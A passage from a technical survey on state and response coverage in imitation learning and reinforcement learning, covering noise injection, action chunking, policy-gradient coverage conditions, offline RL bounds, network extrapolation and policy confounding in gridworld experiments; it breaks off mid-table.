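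Imitation is easier when actions are discrete, such as moves in chess or words in a text. Simchowitz and colleagues cite two earlier results for this case. Ross and Bagnell showed that the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and Foster and colleagues showed that a suitable training loss can sometimes remove the growth entirely. If the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in each of the expert's states, it leaves the expert's path during H steps with probability at most εH. For ε = 0.0001 and 50 steps, this is at most 0.5%. If the error at each step is at most 1, the expected total error is at most εH².

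With continuous actions, the imitator almost never matches the expert exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. In an example from the paper, the average error of a function learned from n noiseless samples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the probability of an exact match remains zero.

The discrete bound relies on departures from the expert's path being rare. It allows for the worst possible behavior after a departure, so a language model that copies its examples well could still behave badly once it has made a mistake.

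### Adding noise to the expert's actions

The positive result above requires an expert whose states are naturally spread out. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that an experimenter can produce enough spread by adding noise. The expert performs half of the runs normally. In the other half, the machine executes the expert's action plus a random disturbance of size σ, but only the expert's intended action is recorded. The learner is trained to copy the expert from both sets of recordings.

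Their theorem assumes that the expert keeps the system incrementally stable and that the expert, the imitator and the dynamics are all smooth. The squared execution error is then at most a constant times

H/σ² × (squared imitation error on the mixed recordings)

The bound now grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. It also tightens as the noise increases, up to a limit that depends on the curvature of the expert and the dynamics. The experimenter collects all the data once, without needing to run the imitator.

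The runs without noise matter because noise pushes the expert off the path the imitator should follow. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the system x_(t+1) = x_t + u_t and the expert u = −x. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, each state after the first equals the latest disturbance. When x has many dimensions, nearly all random disturbances have about the same length, so the noisy states form a shell around zero and almost never come close to it. An imitator could therefore copy the expert perfectly on the shell and still act wrongly at zero.

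Smoothness limits how wrong the imitator can be at zero. The possible error there is proportional to the noise variance σ², so doubling σ quadruples it. Additional noisy runs of the same kind would barely help, but a single clean run would expose the error. Zhang and colleagues call this effect drift. If all the runs are noisy, drift adds a term to the execution error that remains even when the imitator fits them perfectly. Mixing in clean runs removes this term, so the noise can then be large.

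This form of coverage is weaker than *persistent excitation*, which control engineers traditionally ask for when they identify an unknown system. Persistent excitation means varying the actions enough to move the state in every direction, whereas Zhang and colleagues need data only in the directions that noise in the actions excites strongly. An imitator's mistakes are errors in its actions, so they enter the system the same way as the noise does. The recordings therefore contain plenty of corrections in the directions where mistakes grow quickly, and mistakes barely move the state in directions where the noise barely moves it.

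Zhang and colleagues approximate the system near the expert's path as linear. The spread of the noisy states is then about σ²W, where W, the controllability Gramian, is a matrix describing how strongly disturbances in the actions move the state in each direction. The imitator has to match the expert's slope only in directions where W exceeds a threshold. Nonlinear effects also push the state in other directions, but only to second order, so an error of 0.01 along the main directions causes deviations on the scale of 0.0001 elsewhere.

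The argument assumes that only the imitator's mistakes cause deviations. Suppose the state includes a sideways position that no action can affect and that is always zero in the recordings. The theorem can still hold, because the imitator cannot push itself sideways. But a gust of wind could push it into a state for which it has no data. The theorem also assumes that runs begin from the same distribution of starting states as the recordings. It therefore covers the states that imitation errors lead to, but behavior from new kinds of starting states would need other evidence.

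### Comparison with DAgger and DART

Two older methods also collect data on recovery, but over several rounds. DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the trained imitator, has the expert label each state the imitator visited with the action the expert would have taken, adds those labeled states to the data and retrains the imitator. *DART* (Laskey et al., 2017) leaves the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's actions, using an algorithm to tune the amount of noise.

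On average, DART performed 62% better than behavior cloning. In Humanoid, a simulation of a walking human figure, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the controllers that DAgger ran to collect data earned 80% less than the expert. A gap this large would matter on a real robot, where DAgger would let a poor controller run the machine, although reward is not a count of falls.

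Zhang and colleagues compared their simpler procedure with DAgger and DART in Humanoid and in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Runs lasted 300 steps, and half of them had no noise. DAgger and DART split the same number of expert runs into five rounds. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues trained five imitators and tested them on 100 runs.

In HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues tried noise levels of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The highest level changes each of the six action values by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Large enough noise clearly improved on behavior cloning and matched the two iterative methods. In Humanoid, with levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, plain noise was reliable, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to bad runs by DAgger's early controllers and to DART shaping the noise too aggressively.

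Two further tests in HalfCheetah, which changed only the data, support their explanation. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise. Varying the share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

If the noise is too strong, the humanoid falls and the run ends. Zhang and colleagues chose the highest noise level for Humanoid so that the recordings would contain 80% of the steps they would have had without falls. They also caution that equal noise in all actions may not suit robots doing delicate work.

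### Action chunking

Another remedy, *action chunking*, leaves the expert's data unchanged. The controller observes the state once, predicts the next several actions and executes them without observing the state again. This keeps it from making a small error worse by reacting to it wrongly during those actions. It also seems risky, because the controller can't respond to anything that happens in the meantime.

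System 1 above shows how this can help. If no action responds to an error, the error changes according to the system's own dynamics. It first roughly doubles, then falls below its original size after ten steps and below a quarter of that size after 16. A chunk must therefore be long enough for the system to settle. In the first example of this section, where the state grows by 20% per step, an error would become about six times as large during a ten-step chunk, and it would grow even more during a longer one.

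Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking keeps the execution error within a constant factor of the error on the expert's states, however long the task is, if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The proof also assumes that the imitator's plan would be stable in some model of the dynamics, though the model need not be accurate. Predicting a long sequence and executing only its first action does not give this guarantee.

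An experiment tested the theorem on a six-dimensional version of the stable system by Simchowitz and colleagues. Imitators with chunk lengths from 1 to 16 all matched the training data almost perfectly. But those with short chunks, which reacted more often, showed exponential error, and longer chunks reduced it.

Somewhat longer chunks also raised success sharply on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The imitator chose target positions and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them, so the system the imitator controlled was open-loop stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking failed badly there. Chunking can therefore replace extra coverage only where something else already keeps the machine stable.

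Generated data are another way to get more out of fixed recordings. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that long training on a fixed set of recordings can make robot controllers more reliable on average while they lose the ability to succeed from difficult starts. Suppose a controller succeeds half the time from each of two starts. If more training raises one success rate to 100% and lowers the other to 10%, the average rises from 50% to 55%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, averaged over the two starts, falls from 99.9% to 83%. In the study, adding observations and actions from a generative model to the training data largely prevented the loss of ability without lowering average success. But the generative model learns from the same expert, so it adds no information about recoveries the expert never showed.

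### When the expert relies on memory

Robotics researchers widely use action chunking and often attribute its success to reducing compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that it usually matters more that chunking compensates for a controller's lack of memory. Human experts act on things they remember, such as how long they have already paused, while most robot controllers receive only the latest one or two camera frames. A controller that has learned to pause may then pause forever, because every frame of the pause looks the same. Executing a long chunk of actions carries the controller past the pause.

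The test of noise injection used a simulated robot that screws a leg into a table. The expert was a program designed to imitate human habits, such as pausing and repeatedly trying to align the leg. The controllers predicted 15 actions at a time and executed a chunk of 1 to 15 of them before the next observation. If compounding error were the main reason for long chunks, noise should have helped most when the controller executed only one action per observation. Moderate noise raised success in that case, but it also raised success at 8 to 15 actions, with no clear shift toward shorter chunks. A poorly chosen noise level or share of clean runs lowered success.

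Zeng and colleagues consider this test confounded. The noise may have made the expert's intentions harder to infer, which would favor long chunks. But the later recorded actions in each chunk were responses to disturbances that the controller could not predict, and this mismatch would favor short chunks. The experiment does not contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes an expert that reacts only to the current state.

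The other experiments on the same task gave clearer results. When the expert was scripted and used no hidden memory, controllers trained on 100 demonstrations did best executing four actions at a time, while those trained on 200 or more did best taking a new observation after every action. Compounding error was therefore important when data was scarce, but moderate coverage largely removed it as a reason for chunking.

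Zeng and colleagues also tried a variant of DAgger in which a person marks where a failed run began to go wrong and the expert takes over from that point. Three rounds of 40 corrections each mainly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. When the expert relied on memory, the controllers still idled or repeated the same alignment movements. The corrections came from the same expert and contained the same ambiguity. More state coverage could not resolve that ambiguity, because the frames lacked information the expert was using.

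A longer history helped more. With 200 human demonstrations and 16 to 20 frames instead of two, the best controllers executed one or two actions before taking a new observation. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate rose from 75% with two frames to 90% with eight, and the best chunk length fell from eight actions to two. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

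Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, reached a partly similar conclusion with a different test. On 90 simulated tasks, they compared chunking with controllers that choose one action at a time from an observation several steps old. These delayed controllers did at least as well as chunking. They can reproduce some of the delays in human behavior, and reacting to old observations also reduces compounding error. In other settings, delay alone did not explain all of chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like averaging over several controllers, because a chunked controller learns to predict actions from observations of many different ages.

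## Coverage conditions and their cost in high dimensions

For the linear controllers of Razin and colleagues, it is enough for training to reach every direction of the state space, and imitation with added noise can need even less coverage. Theorists have derived coverage conditions for many other kinds of learning, and these require very different amounts of data. The state of the quadcopter from the earlier experiments has 12 dimensions. Covering a state space of that size can take from 12 starting states to more than a trillion, depending on the condition.

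### Starting states for policy gradient

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that policy gradient finds the best controller for a linear system. As in other early work on LQR, the cost penalizes actions and the result requires training starts that span the state space, which takes 12 linearly independent starts in 12 dimensions. Formally, the starting-state covariance, the average of x_0 x_0ᵀ over the training starts, must have full rank.

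The proof uses the fact that the gradient equals 2 × E × S, where S sums x xᵀ over the visited states and E is zero only for the best controller. If S has full rank, the gradient is zero only at the best controller. Otherwise training can stall before reaching it, as in the two-dimensional example above. Starting states that span the space guarantee full rank for any controller, because the visited states include them. Fazel and colleagues note that random disturbances to the system would also suffice.

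Full rank does not guarantee fast training. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the starting-state covariance, which measures coverage in the weakest direction. The excess cost of a controller K over the best controller K* satisfies

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ |S*| / (m² × r) × |∇C(K)|²

where S* is the matrix S for the best controller and r is the smallest penalty on actions. When m is small, a small gradient says little about how good the controller is. Suppose training in two dimensions starts equally often from (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The covariance has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.005. For the fastest of the three methods in the paper, the guarantee then requires at least 690 updates to cut the excess cost a thousandfold. With equal coverage of both directions, the number could be close to 7. All these guarantees also assume that the initial controller already keeps the system stable.

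For tasks with a finite number of states, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) measures coverage with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

D = the largest value, over all states s, of d*(s) / p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that a training run starts in s, and d*(s) is the share of time the best controller spends in s in actual use, with later steps weighted less. If the best controller spends 20% of its time in a state where only 1% of training runs start, D is at least 20. The starts in use may differ from those in training, so D measures how hard it is to extrapolate from the training starts to the ones in use. The number of updates in the paper's guarantee grows with D².

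*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that such a coefficient is finite only if the training distribution gives some probability to every state that matters. If training starts from states chosen uniformly at random, the coefficient is at most the number of states. For 100 states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and D = 100, guaranteeing a reward within 10% of the highest possible takes about 10¹⁴ updates. For 10¹² states and D = 10¹², it takes about 10⁴⁴. These are worst-case figures, and real training usually needs far fewer updates, but a guarantee that requires this many has no practical use.

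With a single training start, D is therefore infinite unless the best controller never leaves that state. A related coefficient, D′, replaces p(s) with the share of time that the controller in training spends in s. If that controller gives every action some probability, it will eventually reach every reachable state, even from a single start. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that a coefficient of this second kind is always finite when only reachable states count. It can still be very large. In an example from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, a chain of H + 2 states has a reward only at its far end, and one of the four actions in each state leads toward it. If the controller picks that action less than a quarter of the time, D′ grows at least like 4^H, which is about 10¹² for H = 20. For H = 600, the gradient is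 smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, which is too small for policy gradient to make practical progress, even though the controller earns at least 75 points less than the best one.

Either a better choice of starting states or deliberate exploration fixes this failure. Starting training runs equally often from all 22 states of the shorter chain caps D at 22. Exploration algorithms such as RMAX, which seek out rarely tried states and actions, can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

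### Predicting from fixed data

A learner that receives a fixed set of recordings cannot explore. The usual condition for this case bounds the concentrability coefficient:

C = the largest value, over all controllers, states s and actions a, of (probability that the controller visits s and takes a) / (probability of s and a in the data)

D compares the training distribution only with the best controller, while C compares it with every possible controller, so C is at least as large as D. A typical bound on the lost reward is C × e / (1 − γ)², where e is the average prediction error on the data and γ is the discount factor. With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1 for C = 10 and 100 for C = 1,000. If the highest possible reward is 10, a bound of 100 gives no information about the loss.

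In some systems, C stays large no matter how much data is collected. If controllers can steer to any one of a trillion states with certainty, at least one of those states makes up no more than a trillionth of the data, so C is at least a trillion.

Covering the features takes less data than covering every state, and it is enough for some problems. If the correct rule is linear in 12 features, ordinary supervised learning from data that cover all 12 directions well gives accurate predictions on any test distribution. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that feature coverage is not enough for long runs, even when the expected reward of every controller is exactly linear in d features and the data cover those features as evenly as possible. In some tasks that meet these conditions, every algorithm needs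 at least on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a controller's total reward over H steps. With 12 features, this is about 60 million samples for ten steps and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ for 20.

The reason is that small errors grow at each step. Suppose there are two possible actions, each described by six of the 12 features. For each action, the data contain six states, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. In an unrecorded state, all six features equal 1/√6, or about 0.41, so its estimated value is 0.41 times the sum of the six recorded values. If all six recorded states lead to the same unrecorded state at the next step, their values share the same error. Adding them makes the error 6/√6, or about 2.45, times as large. After ten steps, it has grown 7,776-fold. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, compensating for this takes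 about 7,776², or 60 million, samples.

These hard tasks have only on the order of d × H states and two actions, so a fairly small dataset can cover every state and action. Such data would make the tasks easy, but covering only the features is not enough.

The lower bound also depends on the data being fixed. Under the same assumption of linear values, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a polynomial guarantee for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, if the starting states used in training cover the features well. That learner can run its current controller and observe the total reward, so it does not have to chain estimates through states it has never seen. Wang and colleagues note that the lower bound can also be avoided with data that resemble what the new controller will encounter, or with much stronger assumptions about the features.

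The same mathematics applies to safety costs and rewards, so an engineer cannot generally rely on good feature coverage in old logs to predict how often a new controller will crash.

### Neural networks away from their data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a network of ReLU units, which pass on only positive inputs, approaches a linear function along any straight line away from the origin outside the training data. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately beyond the training range.

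Suppose a network learns sin(x) from examples between −1 and 1 and, outside that range, continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. At x = 3 it would predict about 1.92, while the correct value is 0.14. The torque from gravity on the pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle from upright, so a network that compensates for gravity well near the top could apply far too much torque lower down.

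If the correct rule is linear, it is sufficient for extrapolation that the training distribution includes a connected region with a point in every direction from the origin, such as a box around the origin. A set of 2d examples also works if it has one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes, which makes 24 examples in 12 dimensions. A linear model would need only 12, but a ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of zero, as in the controller of Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe. In experiments, networks extrapolated much worse when one input never varied in the training data or when some inputs had only one sign.

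The proofs assume two-layer networks of unlimited width, trained with extremely small steps, although experiments with other networks showed the same pattern. They also assume that the network learns from correct answers, so they do not directly cover policy gradient. They are consistent with the earlier suggestion that the quadcopter controller had learned a roughly linear rule for horizontal errors.

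Structure built into a model can also replace coverage. Xu and colleagues found that graph networks whose design matched the steps of a shortest-path algorithm could predict well on graphs larger than those in training. For the pendulum, a designer could supply sin(angle) as an input, which would make the compensation for gravity linear in that input. Both approaches require knowing the right structure in advance.

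Linear growth is a risky default for a controller because its actions get larger as the controller moves further from familiar states. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found that the predictions of several kinds of deep network often moved toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. The two findings concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues move an input ever further along a line, which makes the signals inside the network grow. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker signals, so the network's constant terms dominate its output.

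If a network reverts to a constant output on inputs unlike its training data, a designer can sometimes make that output a cautious one. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes scores 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class scores −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain. A network that reverts to this answer would abstain on unfamiliar inputs without having been trained on them. This helps only where a constant response is safe, and stopping a car on a motorway, for example, can be dangerous. A language model's default is its pretraining prior, which need not be cautious.

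### Safety certificates and the count of cells

Engineers can also try to prove that a controller never leaves a safe region. A *control barrier function* h gives every state a number that is zero or more inside the region and negative outside. Suppose that for every state x in the region

q(x) = h(next state) − (1 − a) × h(x) ≥ 0

for some fixed a between 0 and 1. Then h can never become negative, and every run that starts inside the region stays there.

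When h is a learned function, an engineer can check this inequality only at a finite number of states. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast q can change, extends the result to the states in between. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state in the region is within r of a checked state, then q ≥ L × r at the checked states implies q ≥ 0 throughout the region. For L = 2 and r = 0.05, the required margin is 0.1. Such a proof covers states that no trajectory has visited, if L is a true bound and the next state is predictable.

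The number of states to check grows rapidly with dimension. Between −1 and 1 in one dimension, 20 evenly spaced states put every point within 0.05 of a check. In 12 dimensions, 20 states per axis makes about 4 × 10¹⁵ states, but some points are still more than 0.05 from a check. Each state is at the center of a small 12-dimensional cube whose corners are about 3.5 times as far from the center as its faces are. Keeping every point within 0.05 therefore takes 70 states per axis, or about 10²² states.

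The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten cells per axis, the pendulum has 100 cells and the quadcopter has 10¹². A quadcopter that entered a new cell at every step, 50 times per second, would need more than 600 years to visit them all. Halving the width of the cells would multiply their number by 4,096. Larger margins and slower-changing functions allow wider spacing, but the growth is still exponential.

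### Coverage of a smaller state space

A controller may not need to tell all these cells apart. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an agent that uses an *abstraction*, a function that assigns each history of observations and actions to one of a small number of abstract states. Their theorem allows training and test starts that have nothing in common. It states that

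lost reward ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × the sum of (abstraction error + shift error)

with one term in the sum for the best controller and one for the learned controller. Abstraction error measures how badly the abstract model predicts rewards and next states. Shift error measures how much that model differs between training and testing. Both count each state according to how often it comes up in the test runs.

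In one of their examples, an agent in a corridor first sees a sign pointing left or right toward a goal, then sees nothing until it arrives. Three abstract states are enough to represent this task, one for each sign and one for the goal. An agent that learns from two starts near the goal, one with each sign, can then reach the goal from any distance. But if every training start shows the same sign, the agent learns nothing about the other. Training therefore still needs coverage, but only of the abstract states.

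A second example shows what happens when the abstraction is too fine. An agent on an infinite grid receives only a "warm" or "cold" signal as it moves toward or away from a goal. Mustakim and Lehnert computed controllers with different memory lengths from starts within three steps of the goal, then tested them from 50 steps away. Remembering the last four steps worked best. Shorter memories did not contain enough information about direction. Longer ones produced histories that had not occurred in training, and the agent moved at random when it met them. Each remembered step has eight possibilities (four moves times two signals), so four steps allow up to 4,096 histories and eight steps allow almost 17 million.

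A corollary describes this tradeoff, assuming that the frequencies of visits to abstract states vary randomly between training and testing. With n abstract states and T training steps, the part of the bound due to missed states is proportional to (n − 1)/(T + n − 1). For T = 1,000, this fraction is 9% with 101 abstract states and 91% with 10,001.

The theorem weakens the argument from counting cells, but the difficulty remains. In these examples the researchers chose the abstraction, and they leave open how an agent could learn a good one. The bound also concerns average reward, so a serious error about a state that comes up once in 1,000 steps has little effect on it, even if that state is fatal. An abstraction that kept only the direction to the goal could score well while omitting the shelf of glasses beside the pendulum.

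### Response coverage in language models

With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 pieces, so no training set covers the states of a language model cell by cell. Theorists have instead studied response coverage. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues is

Cov_N = the probability that p_ref(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

for a prompt x and a response y drawn from the reference distribution. They proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A good response of probability 1/1,000 appears at least once in 1,000 samples with a chance of 63%. At a probability of one in a million, the chance is 0.1%.

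The usual measure of progress in pretraining may not show a loss of coverage. In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the model's average divergence from the data kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. A model can lower its average divergence by fitting common responses better, even as rare ones become less likely. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for reinforcement learning after pretraining.

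Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this directly by training models to produce a particular film quote, with a reward only for the exact words. Qwen2-7B's probability of producing the quote rose from 3.5% to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. The larger Qwen3-8B had a measured probability of 0.00% before and after training.

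The researchers also changed the starting probabilities of the same four models. When extra training on the quote first raised these probabilities to between 8% and 43%, every model ended above 92%. When training first suppressed the quote, every model stayed at 0.00%. This is good causal evidence that response coverage matters when the reward is all or nothing.

On one competition mathematics problem, a more informative reward greatly reduced the need for coverage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a success rate of 3.9%. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. With partial credit, the model needs to find only the next step by chance. If each of five steps has a one-in-ten chance, the full solution comes up once in 100,000 attempts, but the first step comes up once in ten. Partial credit therefore resembles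 starting training runs at intermediate points in the chain of steps.

The experiment covered a single problem, and the researchers already knew its solution when they designed the partial credit. After training that suppressed the correct answer, the model earned more and more partial credit but never solved the problem.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful responses. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful response, 1,000 training samples will almost certainly not include one, so training will have nothing to penalize. Over ten million conversations, the model would give about ten harmful responses on average.

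Response coverage also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with random rewards, which contain no information about quality. In one of these models, the damage stayed mostly within the kinds of prompts that training covered. Training on 100 mathematics prompts cut its accuracy on a school mathematics test from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. Training on 10,000 varied prompts made all three scores collapse.

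### Coverage of requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a population of requirements, each with its own loss function, set of situations and acceptable threshold, instead of adding a condition on state coverage. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how well it imitates ordinary driving and another how often it collides in rare hazardous situations. Better ordinary driving then cannot compensate for more collisions, and the designers can choose how much weight hazards carry in testing.

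One of their theorems gives the number of fresh requirements needed to check a finished model. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and we want to be wrong at most 5% of the time when certifying that no more than 1% of requirements fail by a margin above 0.1. It is enough to draw 600 requirements at random, test each on 35 fresh examples and accept the model only if it passes all 600. These 21,000 examples suffice whatever the dimension of the state, because the certificate covers only average performance on each requirement, not performance in individual states.

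The certificate also depends on the population of requirements. If no requirement includes a dangerous situation, testing more of them will not reveal how the model behaves there. The theorem applies only to testing, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it satisfies new ones.

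## Simulated agents trained on few starts or few levels

The coverage conditions in the previous section give worst-case guarantees. Researchers use video games and gridworlds (small mazes made of squares) to study what ordinary training does, because they can train an agent from a few starting states or on a few game levels, then easily test it anywhere. Nearly all of these experiments measure reward, which is only indirect evidence about safety.

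### A rule that the agent learned and then lost

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and then walks right toward two exits, one green and one purple. The agent gains 1 point for taking the matching exit, loses 1 point for taking the other, and loses 0.1 points with every step. It always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so its network also receives the most recent observations to help it remember the signal.

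At first the agent has to use that memory. With practice it settles on two routes, an upper one when the signal is green and a lower one when it is purple. From then on, its location reveals what the signal was, and the network can ignore the signal without losing reward. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*, because the agent's own policy creates the correlation between its location and the right exit.

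The test maze has ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one or the reverse. The agent could have walked the same path in the original maze, so the ice does not lead anywhere new. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. Early in training, scores rose both with and without ice. Once the agents had settled on their routes, the score with ice fell, while the score without ice stayed high.

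To check the cause, the researchers swapped the remembered signal from green to purple, left everything else unchanged and measured how much the agent's action probabilities moved. After 10,000 training steps, the network had learned the correct rule, since the swap had a strong effect in the upper right of the maze, where the agent chooses its exit. After 100,000 steps, the network had lost that rule, and the swap had an effect only at the start.

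The formal definition compares observing with intervening. Let Φ be the part of the state that the controller uses. Policy π confounds Φ if, for some action a,

R^π(Φ, a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives at Φ by following its policy. On the right, an experimenter sets Φ by hand and considers every state that shares it. An agent that reaches the green exit by its usual route always earns 1 point. If someone places it there, it earns 1 or loses 1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that a representation is confounded whenever it leaves out something the full task requires but the current policy makes redundant.

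An agent can also learn to rely on an irrelevant variable. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same steps, it can determine its position from a clock alone. Suau and colleagues cite 2020 work in which game-playing agents relied on the on-screen timer or background clouds.

These agents had visited the states they later failed in. Training as a whole covered enough states, but the last part, which determined the final controller, covered only two narrow routes.

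### Old data and random actions

If the narrowing of the data causes the failure, keeping older data should prevent it. This is easy to test with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the total future reward of each action, called its Q-value. A DQN trains on random draws from a buffer of past experience collected by many earlier versions of the policy.

Suau and colleagues compared PPO and DQN in the maze and two other gridworlds, with ten training runs each. PPO lost its ability to handle the changed versions of all three. DQN, with a buffer of 100,000 steps, stayed optimal in both versions long after it had settled on a policy. Because PPO and DQN differ in many ways, comparing two buffer sizes is more informative. When DQN kept only its latest 10,000 steps, its performance on ice also declined, and the smaller buffer also hurt its performance in the other two gridworlds.

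Random actions helped in two of the three cases. In the icy maze, DQN did well even with the small replay buffer if it kept taking a random action 10% of the time. PPO held up when random moves replaced 20% of its actions. Random actions also worked in a grid where the agent's choices had stopped depending on its row because its usual route stayed in the top row.

In a corridor called Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at the left end and then open a door at the right end. It learns that being near the door means having the key. It fails the test, where it starts near the door without the key and tries to open the door anyway.

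*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a slightly different version of this corridor that suggest why noise was not enough. An agent that moves at random lacks the key on 16.8% of its visits to the last square before the door. With two possible moves, an agent that moves at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks the best move will pick the best move 90% of the time overall. Such an agent lacks the key on fewer than one visit in 1,000. Noise produces many small detours, but reaching that square without the key takes a long series of wrong moves. A single training start beside the door would supply the missing state.

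### A remedy that adds no data

Suau's main proposal changes how strongly each action affects training. The simplest policy gradient methods weight each action by its Q-value. Many newer ones use the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the average value V of the situation as the controller represents it. Suau shows that the advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − P) × (Q(s, a) − Q_other)

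Here P is the share of this state and action among all those that look the same to the controller, and Q_other is the average Q-value of the rest. Common experiences have a P near 1, so their advantage is small.

In Key2Door, suppose a controller sees only its location and still moves at random. On the last square, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values makes moving right more likely after each success, and failures have no effect. The corresponding advantages are 0.305 and −0.695, so training on advantages also makes moving right less likely after each failure. Although the agent has the key on 83% of its visits, failures then account for about 31% of the total size of the updates to that action. Once the policy picks the best move 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so a success hardly changes the network, while a rare failure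 has almost its full effect.

In the same three gridworlds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and changed versions, but agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the changed ones. The result held for both PPO and REINFORCE.

This seems to contradict the 2023 study, in which PPO failed although it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes that failure to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in every batch to a standard size, which makes the small ones large again. When he switched this rescaling back on, the benefit disappeared. Larger batches, which are more likely to contain a rare failure, improved the agents trained on Q-values in two of the gridworlds but made little difference in the icy maze.

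Training on advantages still requires coverage, because the advantage can only amplify failures that occur in the data. It may also increase coverage indirectly. In the icy maze, agents trained on Q-values ended up taking the same route every time, while those trained on advantages kept using several. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the improvement due to the weighting from the improvement due to more varied data. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, since the three environments tested were designed to expose the problem.

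### Taking over from another agent

A relay test checks for similar failures in agents not designed to fail. One agent runs for a while, then a second takes over where the first stopped. If the first agent was doing well, at least one controller could have continued successfully from that state, so if the second agent fails, an unrecoverable state is unlikely to be the reason.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh reported such tests in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), using MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control the joints of walking and running figures. Well-trained agents often failed when they started from states outside their own usual trajectories. Suau and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of policy confounding. The simulator is deterministic, so an agent can memorize which action goes with each posture on its own path, and another agent's postures may look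 quite different. Lack of practice in those postures would also explain the failures, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without a check like the swapped signal.

### Demonstrations that cover part of a maze

In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave imitation learners expert demonstrations covering 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the possible scenarios in a simulated maze. They measured how often each learner reached its goal, using four training runs per setting.

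Two of the methods, diffusion policy and flow-matching policy, only train the agent to copy the recorded actions. Others also have it practice in the maze. AIRL, for example, trains a classifier to tell the agent's behavior from the expert's and rewards the agent for behavior that looks like the expert's. FA-OPD, the paper's own method, adds a second signal from a teacher network trained on the demonstrations, which suggests an action in each state the agent visits, much as the expert does in DAgger.

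| Method | 25% covered | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching policy (copying only) | 51% | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| Diffusion policy (copying only) | 53% | 74% | 84% | 89% |
| AIRL (copying and practice) | 81% | 85% | 90% | 87% |
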